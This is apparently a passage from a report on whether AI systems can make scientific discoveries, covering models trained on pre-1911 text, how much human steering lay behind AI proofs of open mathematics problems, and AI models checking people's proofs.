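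Mentat also describes a hobbyist who tried this with a small model. It produced "flashes of relativity" but then explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. A person who already knows relativity can easily read too much into such flashes, so this is hardly evidence of discovery. It is also weak evidence of a limit on what language models can discover, because the models trained on old text are small. One of the larger ones, Ranke-4B, described by a University of Zurich group in 2025, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, in versions whose text ends in 1913 or later years. DeepSeek's model was trained on 185 times as much text. By the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model like Ranke-4B has nearly twice as much avoidable loss as Gopher, a 2021 model that could not have proved any of the theorems above.

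More money won't entirely solve this, since people before 1911 wrote far less than the trillions of tokens a frontier model needs. Researchers could add reinforcement learning on mathematics, but they would have to keep out modern notation and problems that hint at curved space. They would also need to word the question carefully, because asking the model to reconcile gravity with the principle of relativity would already tell it where to look.

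### What people contributed

There is evidence that the systems have solved open problems, including some of the hardest in mathematics. In the natural sciences, most of the cases in this report recombine existing ideas. It's still unclear whether any system has formed a new concept that people will go on to use, partly because mathematicians have barely started to read the longest proofs.

People chose the problems that the systems solved. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that after OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, people got two older models to prove one of them in an ordinary chat, once they knew it was within reach. Much of the difficulty had apparently been in knowing what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement of a crucial lemma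 (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. Models must already do some of this, since a proof of 17 million lines contains many lemmas that no person formulated. But nobody seems to have reported an AI system producing a question that mathematicians then took up as important.

The amount of steering varied widely. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and chose the approach. OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, assigned them to different versions of the problem, and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. Epoch AI gave no guidance at all, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Human steering is therefore not always necessary to solve an open problem. It is hard to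 say how often steering helps. Noam Brown of OpenAI has acknowledged that the company tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it has not disclosed how many.

Software now does most of the checking in mathematics, and AI systems also check people's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People still have to explain what the proofs mean, and the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that work on the Riemann Hypothesis "can begin" now that a proof exists.

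A problem with no promising method to follow would be a better test of whether the systems can come up with new concepts. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, thinks its unsolved half, proving that the theory allows no massless particles, is such a problem. He told Mint that there is nothing like Balaban's work to build on for that half, and guessed that a proof is "pretty far off".
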